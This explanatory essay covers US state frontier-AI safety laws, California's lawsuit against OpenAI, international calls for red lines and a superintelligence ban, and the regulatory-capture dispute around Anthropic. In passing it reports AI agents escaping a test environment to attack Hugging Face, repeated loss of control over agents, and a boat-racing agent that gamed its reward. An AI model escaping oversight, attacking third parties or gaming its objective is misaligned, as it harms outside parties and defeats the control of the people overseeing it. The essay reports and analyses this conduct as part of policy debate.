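Twenty-six state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress in September 2026 to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

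Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws, but also requires large developers to hire independent auditors (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors must check every year whether a developer has complied (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement doesn't start until 2028. The fines match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins.

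The bill had support from both parties. Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, reported that lawmakers amended it to address concerns from Senate Republicans and Anthropic about who could act as an auditor and how to protect company secrets. OpenAI, which had withheld support from SB 53 until it became law, backed the New York and Illinois laws.

An audit makes it harder for a company to publish a good plan and ignore it. But if Cedar followed a weak plan perfectly, the auditor would have to report that Cedar complied.

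Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect created a national framework. That seems right for large developers, which can write one framework and publish it everywhere. The laws' similarity also undermines the complaint about 50 conflicting regimes, at least for frontier safety, since New York rewrote its law to match California's and Illinois copied both.

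### How far the laws limit development

SB 53 does limit a developer in one way, by requiring it to follow its own framework. If Cedar's framework rules out releasing a model with certain dangerous abilities until specific protections are in place, Cedar breaks the law by releasing the model without them. Under the voluntary system, it would have risked only embarrassment. However, Cedar still controls how strict the limit is, because it can weaken the framework before releasing the model, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change.

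In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI disputed this and said the wording was ambiguous. Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a breach would be especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to an updated version of the Fortune story. SB 53 may encourage developers to write vague promises, because vagueness makes them harder to prosecute.

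A more serious test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the attack itself, though the state said SB 53 did not require a report (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). The emergency office told Mission Local in a statement that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

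The state's reading is hard to dispute for three of the four kinds of incident, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth kind, deception of the developer, is less clear. Its definition excludes only tests designed to draw out deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking skills. But the state would still have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

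SB 1047 would have fitted the case better because it would have required a report when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. New York's original bill would also have fitted better. Wiener called Newsom's choice of the narrower law a mistake.

### Lawsuits under older laws

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI had admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly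 disclosed only 27 incidents.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled out one company over a problem that every major laboratory had found. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The unfair competition law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents against the two OpenAI entities, the total would be only $400,000, but it could be far higher if the court instead counted every customer OpenAI had misled. Bonta also wants a court order to make OpenAI change its practices, which could include restrictions on how the company tests models before release. SB 53 doesn't restrict that testing.

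Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, had already drafted a similar case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on the older law. Private groups have little choice, because only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

These cases also raise doubts about how much SB 53 has informed the government. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules, which is a reasonable purpose for a first law. But Bonta needed subpoenas to investigate OpenAI's incidents, and complains that the company answered with little more than public material.

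### California's next proposals

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had declined to support a year earlier. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve security throughout development. These changes would close the gap that OpenAI's own agents had exposed. Darren Kimura, who runs a company selling AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost of the safeguards could also protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he thought the safeguards might still be necessary.

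In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

The recommendations his administration published on 18 November go much further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during training and before release. Officials could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. They could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

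These recommendations would limit development itself, and the last is stricter than anything in SB 1047. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide whether to adopt them.

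## Calls for international prohibitions: red lines and superintelligence

In the autumn of 2025, two campaigns called for AI bans that would apply everywhere, whereas Newsom's recommendations of November 2026 could bind only companies that operate in California. The Global Call for AI Red Lines called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what nobody may do with AI or build into it. A month later, the Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human ability. Nonprofits organised both campaigns. Some senior employees of frontier developers signed, but Altman, Amodei and Musk signed neither.

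### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a high-level UN meeting in New York on 22 September 2025. Its launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists three organisers: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, and those totals have since passed 300 and 90.

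The signers urge governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, defines a red line as a ban on a use or behaviour of AI too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Its six examples of banned uses include letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, killing people without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, and passing a chatbot off as a human.

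Bans on behaviours concern what a system can do. The website gives four examples:

- releasing, without controls, AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure by hacking;
- deploying AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction;
- developing or deploying AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation;
- developing AI that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it.

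Only the last two would stop a company from building something. The ban on self-improvement has a large exception, since it allows a company to authorise its AI to design a more capable successor.

The organisers do not endorse any of these examples and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. This made the Call easier to sign, because signers only had to believe that governments should agree on some red lines, and could differ on which ones.

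The signers from frontier developers were senior, but none ran a company. The launch release named OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, Anthropic chief information security officer Jason Clinton, and Google DeepMind principal scientist Ian Goodfellow. The website also lists Peter Norvig, a director of engineering at Google, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who was not named in the launch release. They signed as individuals. The only well-known model developer on the list of organisations is Z.ai, a Chinese company.

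Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* (2025) noted that Altman, Amodei and Musk had all backed earlier warnings but not this call for global rules, and attributed the difference to the industry's preference for non-binding promises. That explanation fits Altman's testimony in May. It fits Amodei less well, since by the time of the call he had asked Congress for a disclosure law, though never for a prohibition.

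### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would stay in force until most scientists agreed that developers could build such a system safely and keep it under control, and until the idea also had "strong public buy-in".

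The prohibition has no time limit, unlike the pause sought in 2023, and does not apply to existing models. The blogger thezvi, who signed the statement calling for the prohibition, places the statement between the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk of May 2023, which proposed no rule (thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*).

The signers were unusually varied. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio alongside Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. More than 2,000 people had signed on launch day, according to The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. The total reached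 71,390 by July 2026, including 5,000 from a separate petition.

Few people at the companies the statement was aimed at signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI who had signed, none of them in company leadership. It found no signatories from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba's cloud business. Peng Zhang of Z.ai was the only chief executive of a frontier developer to sign.

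The Daily Beast reported that the campaign's material included Altman's description of superhuman AI as the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Musk's warning that it could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. This may have confused some readers, since both remarks were about ten years old and neither man had endorsed the prohibition.

### What the poll measured

The institute released a poll alongside the statement. The research firm Bryson Gillette had surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Of those surveyed, 64% thought "superhuman AI" should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed.

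That figure combines two groups. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows that 30% chose "never", which leaves about 34% who took the statement's own position of a ban with conditions. The combined figure is a fair measure of support for a ban now. But with 30% choosing "never", the second condition, "strong public buy-in", might be hard to meet. If it meant the approval of 70% of adults, everyone outside the "never" group would have to agree.

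Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and said that 95% of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that 5% wanted development as quickly as possible, and he seems to have subtracted that figure from 100. His 95% therefore includes people who were unsure or ambivalent. It also includes some who were content with the status quo, since Bryson Gillette classed 16% of adults as accepting the development of superhuman AI under current conditions.

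The wording and order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Before giving an opinion, respondents read a description of superhuman AI and rated lists of its benefits and risks. The description was fairly balanced, mentioning "enormous benefits" as well as "extreme risks", but few people had probably thought about the subject in these terms before. When asked how AI should be regulated, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. The three most popular approaches also included regulation like that of medicines and the far lighter regulation applied to ordinary software, so many people evidently agreed with incompatible proposals. The poll is decent evidence that Americans were uneasy about superintelligence, but weak evidence that they had chosen a particular policy.

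### What laboratory leaders proposed instead

Among those who did not sign but had their own ideas about how to handle AI at or beyond human level, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, came closest to the campaigners. In February 2025 he suggested three international institutions. One would be a joint research centre for artificial general intelligence (AGI), like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Another would monitor unsafe projects, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear programmes. The third, which he compared to a technical United Nations, would bring many countries together to oversee the rest. In April he told TIME that the lack of international standards and cooperation kept him up at night.

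Hassabis proposed coordination between governments. An inspectorate like the IAEA would eventually need a treaty, but he didn't say what its inspectors could forbid, or what his own company should do if governments failed to create it.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, offered voluntary restraint. On 6 November 2025, he announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence", very advanced AI that would serve people and stay within limits, for example by specialising in medical diagnosis. The following month, he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing a system if it could run away from human control. Neither Hassabis nor OpenAI offered a condition for stopping development. But Microsoft would decide for itself whether a system met Suleyman's condition, and no law would prevent the company from dropping this commitment.

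OpenAI published its position on the same day as Suleyman's announcement. It described the risks of superintelligence as potentially catastrophic and wrote that nobody should deploy such a system without being able to align and control it reliably. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reported that the company also urged global safety standards and testing before deployment. OpenAI said the whole field might have to slow down as AI became able to improve itself. It mainly proposed coordination, with frontier developers agreeing on shared safety principles and working with the governments of several countries. It wanted little extra regulation of existing models and repeated its objection to a patchwork of state laws.

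The Statement on Superintelligence would ban the development of superintelligence, while OpenAI's similar-sounding rule would allow a company to build and test it but not deploy it. The difference matters if a system can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's own agents did in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face during a test.

The three positions show that people inside AI companies were also concerned about superintelligence. None of the three proposed a law that would stop a company from building it, and such a prohibition would have required more of their companies than any of these ideas.

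### Definitions, verification and China

Critics of the Statement on Superintelligence first complained that it was vague. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it counterproductive and silly. According to thezvi's account, Ball would have stayed silent if the signers had opposed superintelligence permanently. He worried about the promise to lift the ban once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, because he couldn't see how research could continue in the meantime. Scientists may need to study increasingly capable systems to learn how to control them, and a strict ban could prevent that.

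Tegmark answered that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball thought a child-labour law was far easier to implement. The writer Scott Alexander defended the statement as a declaration of intent, to which specialists could add details later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised that Ball objected, since he assumed the drafters had added the conditions to win over people like Ball.

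Tegmark and Alexander are right that a political demand does not have to be a draft statute. But the lack of a settled definition is a bigger problem here than it was for child labour, because the institute itself used more than one. The statement's introduction refers to AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the launch release says "most". A model that is better than any human at mathematics, programming and law but cannot run a company or plan a military campaign might count as superintelligence under the release's wording but not under the statement's. A developer would need to know which wording applied before it started training, when it could only guess at the model's abilities.

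Ball also objected that only an enormously powerful global organisation could enforce the ban. thezvi replied that critics who reject this option are in effect choosing to build superintelligence as soon as possible, and that other arrangements may exist. Another participant noted that governments already ban products they consider unsafe without centralising power. Drug regulation is an example, though a country that approves a dangerous drug mostly harms its own patients. An uncontrollable AI built in one country would affect the others too, so national regulators would need some way to check on each other.

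The Red Lines campaign has a more detailed proposal for a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body, modelled on the IAEA, to verify compliance. Inspectors could probably detect the largest training runs, because these need huge data centres and many chips. They would find it much harder to establish what a finished model can do, or how an army uses it. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Although this is the most widely accepted red line, neither country is likely to let inspectors into its nuclear command centres to check compliance.

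Bengio, one of the Call's best-known signers, acknowledged the gap when he spoke to the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, two days after the Call's launch. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council on Artificial intelligence*, he supported the red lines but said that agreements would need advances in verification technology, "because countries may not trust each other". Researchers were working on this technology in both software and hardware. So he thought that governments did not yet have the tools to verify the agreement he wanted them to reach within 15 months.

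The campaign's historical examples are also less encouraging than they look. Its website cites the Biological Weapons Convention, agreed during the Cold War, as proof that rivals can cooperate. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspections, so it could do little to prevent this. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent because it has an inspectorate, which has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons.

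The most influential objection in Washington was that China would continue regardless. If only American companies stopped, a Chinese company might build superintelligence first, and Americans would have given up their lead without making anyone safer. Supporters of the bans agree that one country shouldn't stop alone, so they want an international agreement. Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, argued that neither country wins by building something it can't control. Several prominent Chinese scientists, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, signed the Red Lines call. Z.ai's support for both campaigns shows that at least one Chinese developer saw some advantage in common limits, but neither the company nor the scientists can commit the Chinese government to them.

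### Washington's answer

At the same Security Council meeting, Kratsios, the White House science director, said the United States "totally" rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that he also called existential risk an "ideological fixation". Only a day earlier, Trump had offered to lead an international effort to use AI to enforce the ban on biological weapons.

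CSIS notes that Kratsios wanted American AI to become the global benchmark and offered to help other countries build their own systems on American technology. The administration hoped to spread its standards through exports, without accepting rules that others had helped write.

Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, disputed Kratsios' description of the UN's work, telling NBC that governments would keep the power to regulate (*U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). Gill's point holds for the UN's existing plans, since neither the scientific panel nor the annual discussion of AI governance that the General Assembly created in August 2025 can order a country to do anything. But a treaty on red lines with independent inspectors would give an international body some authority over American companies, so Kratsios' objection does apply to the campaign's proposal.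 Axios (2025) concluded that the United States might stay out of any global agreement on AI disasters.

White House advisers did not support the Statement on Superintelligence either. Sriram Krishnan, a senior adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. The label was inaccurate because the statement did not call for limits on ordinary AI. As thezvi observed, Krishnan also didn't expect even human-level AI soon. If he was right, the ban would have done American companies little harm for years. Sacks also did not sign, and had publicly dismissed people who warned of the dangers of superintelligence as a "doomer industrial complex". Tegmark said he was in touch with Sacks and that controls on superintelligence were compatible with Sacks' wish to push AI forward, according to China Daily (2025).

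Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Sacks had moved to an outside advisory council and that Krishnan planned to leave by the end of the month. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that a powerful new model had led the administration to reconsider its dismissal of AI's dangers. The administration's stated position on international rules was slower to change. In February, Kratsios had told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that too many international forums, including the UN's AI dialogue, kept up "a general atmosphere of fear" (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He repeated that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

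### China and Britain

China presented itself as a supporter of international cooperation. On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang released a plan for global AI governance in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The Chinese plan gives the UN a central role and supports common safety standards and risk assessment. At the Security Council in September, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, again backed a central role for the UN, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

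This language was much friendlier than Washington's, but the Chinese plan did not propose to prohibit superintelligence or set a deadline for red lines. Much of it concerned sharing technology and helping developing countries use AI. Li warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. His government had reason to complain, since Chinese companies couldn't buy the best American chips. China's support for UN governance therefore doesn't show whether it would accept limits on its own developers, let alone inspections of their data centres.

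In December 2025, more than 100 members of Britain's House of Commons and House of Lords called for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, in a campaign coordinated by the nonprofit ControlAI. They wanted Prime Minister Keir Starmer to act independently of the White House. Des Browne, a former defence secretary who joined the call, compared the danger of superintelligence to that of nuclear war. Jonathan Berry, a former AI minister, proposed global rules that would require developers of models above certain thresholds of power to show that the models had been tested and had an off switch.

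Berry's proposal was closer to mandatory testing than to prohibition. It also resembled the governing Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promise of binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Ministers had repeatedly delayed a bill, and they replied to the parliamentarians that existing rules already covered AI.

### The end-of-2026 deadline

Governments will not meet the Red Lines deadline. By early December 2026 they had not reached the kind of international agreement the Call demanded, and the few weeks left are not enough to negotiate one with enforcement. The campaign's own account, which runs to about mid-year, lists six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty. Participants repeatedly identified the same six areas of concern, including loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. This was useful preparation,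 but no government in the account had started treaty negotiations.

The organisers had hoped countries would endorse a first set of red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. They report a workshop alongside the summit, but no endorsement. They also list Vance and Pope Francis among the leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails. The list is poor evidence of progress, because Vance's speech in Paris suggested the opposite and Francis died five months before the campaign began.

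The Call's deadline was never consistent with the campaign's own plan. An agreement is supposed to be in operation by the end of 2026, but the timetable on the campaign's website ends that year with a UN resolution or a ministerial statement to launch treaty negotiations. The deadline is also ambitious compared with one of the campaign's precedents, the landmine ban. Canada challenged other governments to ban landmines in October 1996, and they signed a treaty about 14 months later, in December 1997, partly by going ahead without the United States, Russia and China. A similar coalition could agree on AI red lines, but the treaty would not cover most of the world's frontier developers unless the United States and China joined.

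Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the need for guardrails on AI at their 2026 summit, according to the campaign's website. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Pachocki signed that statement too, and this time Amodei also signed.

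## The White House charge of regulatory capture

White House advisers dismissed the campaign against superintelligence as alarmism and made a more specific complaint about Anthropic. In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of frightening people about AI to get rules that would suit it and hurt smaller rivals. He was still saying so in August 2026, and by then Anthropic was asking for much stricter rules.

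### The exchange of October 2025

The dispute began with a speech that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, gave at a conference in Berkeley and published on 13 October. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only a pile of clothes or a lampshade, but Clark said that people who turn the light on AI find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He called himself an optimist about the technology, but also "deeply afraid".

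Clark cited recent tests in which Anthropic's latest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had shown more signs of situational awareness, meaning it sometimes acted as though it knew it was an AI tool. He also said that AI systems were writing substantial pieces of the code used to build later systems, though this was not yet self-improving AI. His other example dated from 2016, when he and Amodei worked at OpenAI. They had written about an AI agent that learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in circles, hitting the same targets and repeatedly setting itself on fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Clark thought developers of language models still faced the same problem, since a system can do well on the measure they chose without doing what they wanted.

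Clark's requests were much milder than his imagery. He wanted companies to listen to the public, and he wanted people to demand information from them. He said people anxious about jobs should "force us to share economic data", and those anxious about misaligned AI should make companies publish details about it. These are demands for disclosure, the weakest kind of limit. But a suspicious reader could point to another passage, in which Clark said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things".

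Sacks responded on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The Decoder reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas.

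Other people in the industry then took sides. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his investment firm, Greylock, owned a stake in it. Sacks called Hoffman a funder of "dirty tricks" against Trump, and Musk endorsed Sacks in one word. This exchange had little to do with regulation, but Krishnan, Sacks' colleague at the White House, said that AI safety groups were exploiting their position in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country".

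Amodei (2025) replied on 21 October with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He listed the company's work with the government, including a defence agreement worth up to $200 million, and its praise for Trump's AI Action Plan. He said Anthropic had disagreed with only one proposed part of the budget bill, the ten-year ban on state AI rules. He still preferred a national standard, but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He pointed out that SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, and wrote that damaging the start-up ecosystem "makes no sense for us" because tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers.

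Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) argued that both sides were open to a charge of hypocrisy. Sacks and several of his colleagues came from wealthy technology investment circles with their own interest in the rules. Anthropic professed to fear AI while raising and spending billions to advance it.

In a November interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a handful of companies and people were making the decisions about AI, and that this was one reason he had always favoured regulation. Anderson Cooper then asked, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*).

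That is a good argument for public control of AI, but it doesn't rebut Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. If companies capture a regulator, the same few people keep making the decisions, and the public has a harder time seeing that they do.

### Three claims in one accusation

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that industries often seek regulation because governments can do things for them that they can't do alone, such as keeping out new competitors. In a 2014 book, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter definition, which required both that a rule serve the industry at the public's expense and that the industry deliberately brought this about. By that standard, a company's gain from a rule isn't enough to prove capture. For example, DNA suppliers that already screen their orders would gain from compulsory screening,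 but the public might gain too.

Sacks' post combined three claims:

- Anthropic's warnings are insincere, or at least exaggerated for effect.
- The rules it wants would favour large developers over small ones.
- It is mainly responsible for the states' AI laws.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. Whether an executive is frightened or cynical does not determine whether the proposed rule would ruin start-ups or whether the country needs it.

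### Are the warnings sincere?

In 2016, five years before they founded Anthropic and long before they had a product to protect, Clark and Amodei were writing about AI systems that pursue the wrong goal. Their warnings have also done them some harm, which makes it harder to explain the warnings as only a commercial tactic. Axios predicted in October 2025 that Anthropic's regulatory efforts would not help it in Trump's Washington, and the company later fell into a serious dispute with the Pentagon.

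Axios noted that Anthropic's warnings about AI may help it recruit researchers who care about safety. The warnings may also work as advertising, because calling a model dangerously capable also tells customers that it is capable.

Rogelberg reports that critics have accused Anthropic of "safety theater", which Amodei denied. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned in February 2026, wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Amodei admitted the same month that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". This is decent evidence that Anthropic sometimes falls short of its principles, but weak evidence that its leaders don't believe what they say about AI. It has no bearing on people like Bengio, who give similar warnings without running a frontier developer. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety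 concerns*, Albergotti (2025) called the theory that AI safety is just one company's commercial tactic a convenient line for people who want to speed AI up.

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack that AI had carried out without substantial human involvement. When Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, reacted with alarm, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him on X, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." LeCun said these people were using "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence".

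LeCun had an interest of his own, since Meta was then the best-known American company giving away powerful models for others to run and modify. Anthropic was also right that AI systems were becoming dangerous hackers, whatever its motives in 2025. Its Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities in 2026, including some in every major operating system, and that July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

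The sincerity of the warnings also settles less of the dispute than both sides assume. The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how "bootleggers and Baptists" could support the same ban on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because it removed their legal competition. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who later paid for a campaign against AI regulation, applied the idea to AI in a 2023 essay. One company can easily have both motives. Amodei may believe every word of his warnings and still prefer, perhaps without noticing, rules that his own company would find easiest to follow.

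### What a rule costs large and small developers

The economic part of the charge depends on fixed costs. Suppose a disclosure law costs every developer the same $2 million a year for staff, lawyers and reports. The large developer below has annual revenue of $7 billion, the rate Amodei gave for Anthropic in his October statement. The last column exempts companies with revenue below $500 million.

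| Developer | Annual revenue | Share of revenue without an exemption | Share with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $10 million | 20% | 0 |
| Medium | $600 million | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| Large | $7 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Without an exemption, Sacks has a strong case, because the small developer loses a fifth of its revenue, 700 times the large developer's share. The exemption removes that burden. The medium-sized developer is then worst off, paying a third of one per cent of its revenue, nearly twelve times the large developer's share, but that is unlikely to drive it out of the market.

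SB 53 nearly fits the last column of the table. Amodei slightly overstated the exemption when he wrote that the law exempts any company below $500 million in annual revenue, because smaller frontier developers still have a few inexpensive duties. He also said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. Anthropic suggested a threshold of around $100 million in July 2025, so California's legislators exempted more companies than Anthropic had proposed.

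The cost of training is a far higher barrier than these rules. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and $2 million is 2% of that. A start-up with the money to train such a model can afford to describe its safety tests. The claim that the rules Anthropic supported in 2025 would crush small rivals is therefore weak.

The charge of regulatory capture became stronger in 2026 as Anthropic asked for more regulation. In July, while announcing a political donation, the company said that governments should "ultimately have a way to slow or block" the release of models that seriously risk catastrophe, and that developers should have to submit to independent evaluation (Anthropic 2026). If complying with such a system cost each developer $50 million a year, a medium-sized developer with revenue of about $600 million would pay 8.3% of its revenue, and a large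 one with about $7 billion would pay 0.7%. Anthropic would pay under 0.1%, since by August its revenue was running at about $65 billion a year.

Delay might hurt small developers even more than fees. A large company that has to wait three months for approval can keep selling its previous model, while a newcomer with only one model may have nothing to sell as its investors' money runs out.

*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a dispute in August 2026 in which Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, made this argument. The DMV is the state office where Americans queue for driving licences, and Cruz had used the same comparison against SB 1047. Sacks predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and said they would handicap the United States against China. His larger objection was that frontier AI is "too powerful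 to centralize". He argued that if a few companies and a government agency decide who may have the best models, that concentration of power is itself a danger, whatever anyone intended.

The dispute had started when the investor Gavin Baker said on Sacks' podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself.

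Amodei responded that libertarians in Silicon Valley wrongly assumed that all regulation leads to capture, while many people elsewhere assumed that it always restrains corporate power. He said the effect "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". According to him, Anthropic tried to design proposals that would slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, usually by exempting companies with low revenue or training budgets, or less capable models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the computing power it needs.

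Kahn sided mostly with Amodei. He accepted that large restaurant chains find it easier than small ones to comply with safety rules, but pointed out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He also noted that China has some AI laws stricter than America's. The restaurant comparison is evidence against the idea that regulation always destroys competition, but it applies less well to an industry with a handful of leading firms, where losing even one or two would matter.

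The fixed-cost argument is most convincing for small custom models. Suppose a hospital spends $200,000 adapting a model to its own records, and a law then requires a $100,000 test. The test raises the cost by half, and a hospital with ten such models has to pay for ten tests. Neither the state laws nor Anthropic's proposals are aimed at models like these. Opponents can fairly reply that once an agency exists, a later legislature can lower its thresholds.

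LeCun's worry about open models also applies more to some rules than to others. A disclosure law does them little harm, since a company can publish a safety plan and then release the model. But a company could not fully comply with an order to withdraw an open model, because nobody can recall copies that thousands of people have already downloaded. Amodei said in August 2026 that he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks, but he would have to show how a power to block models could do both.

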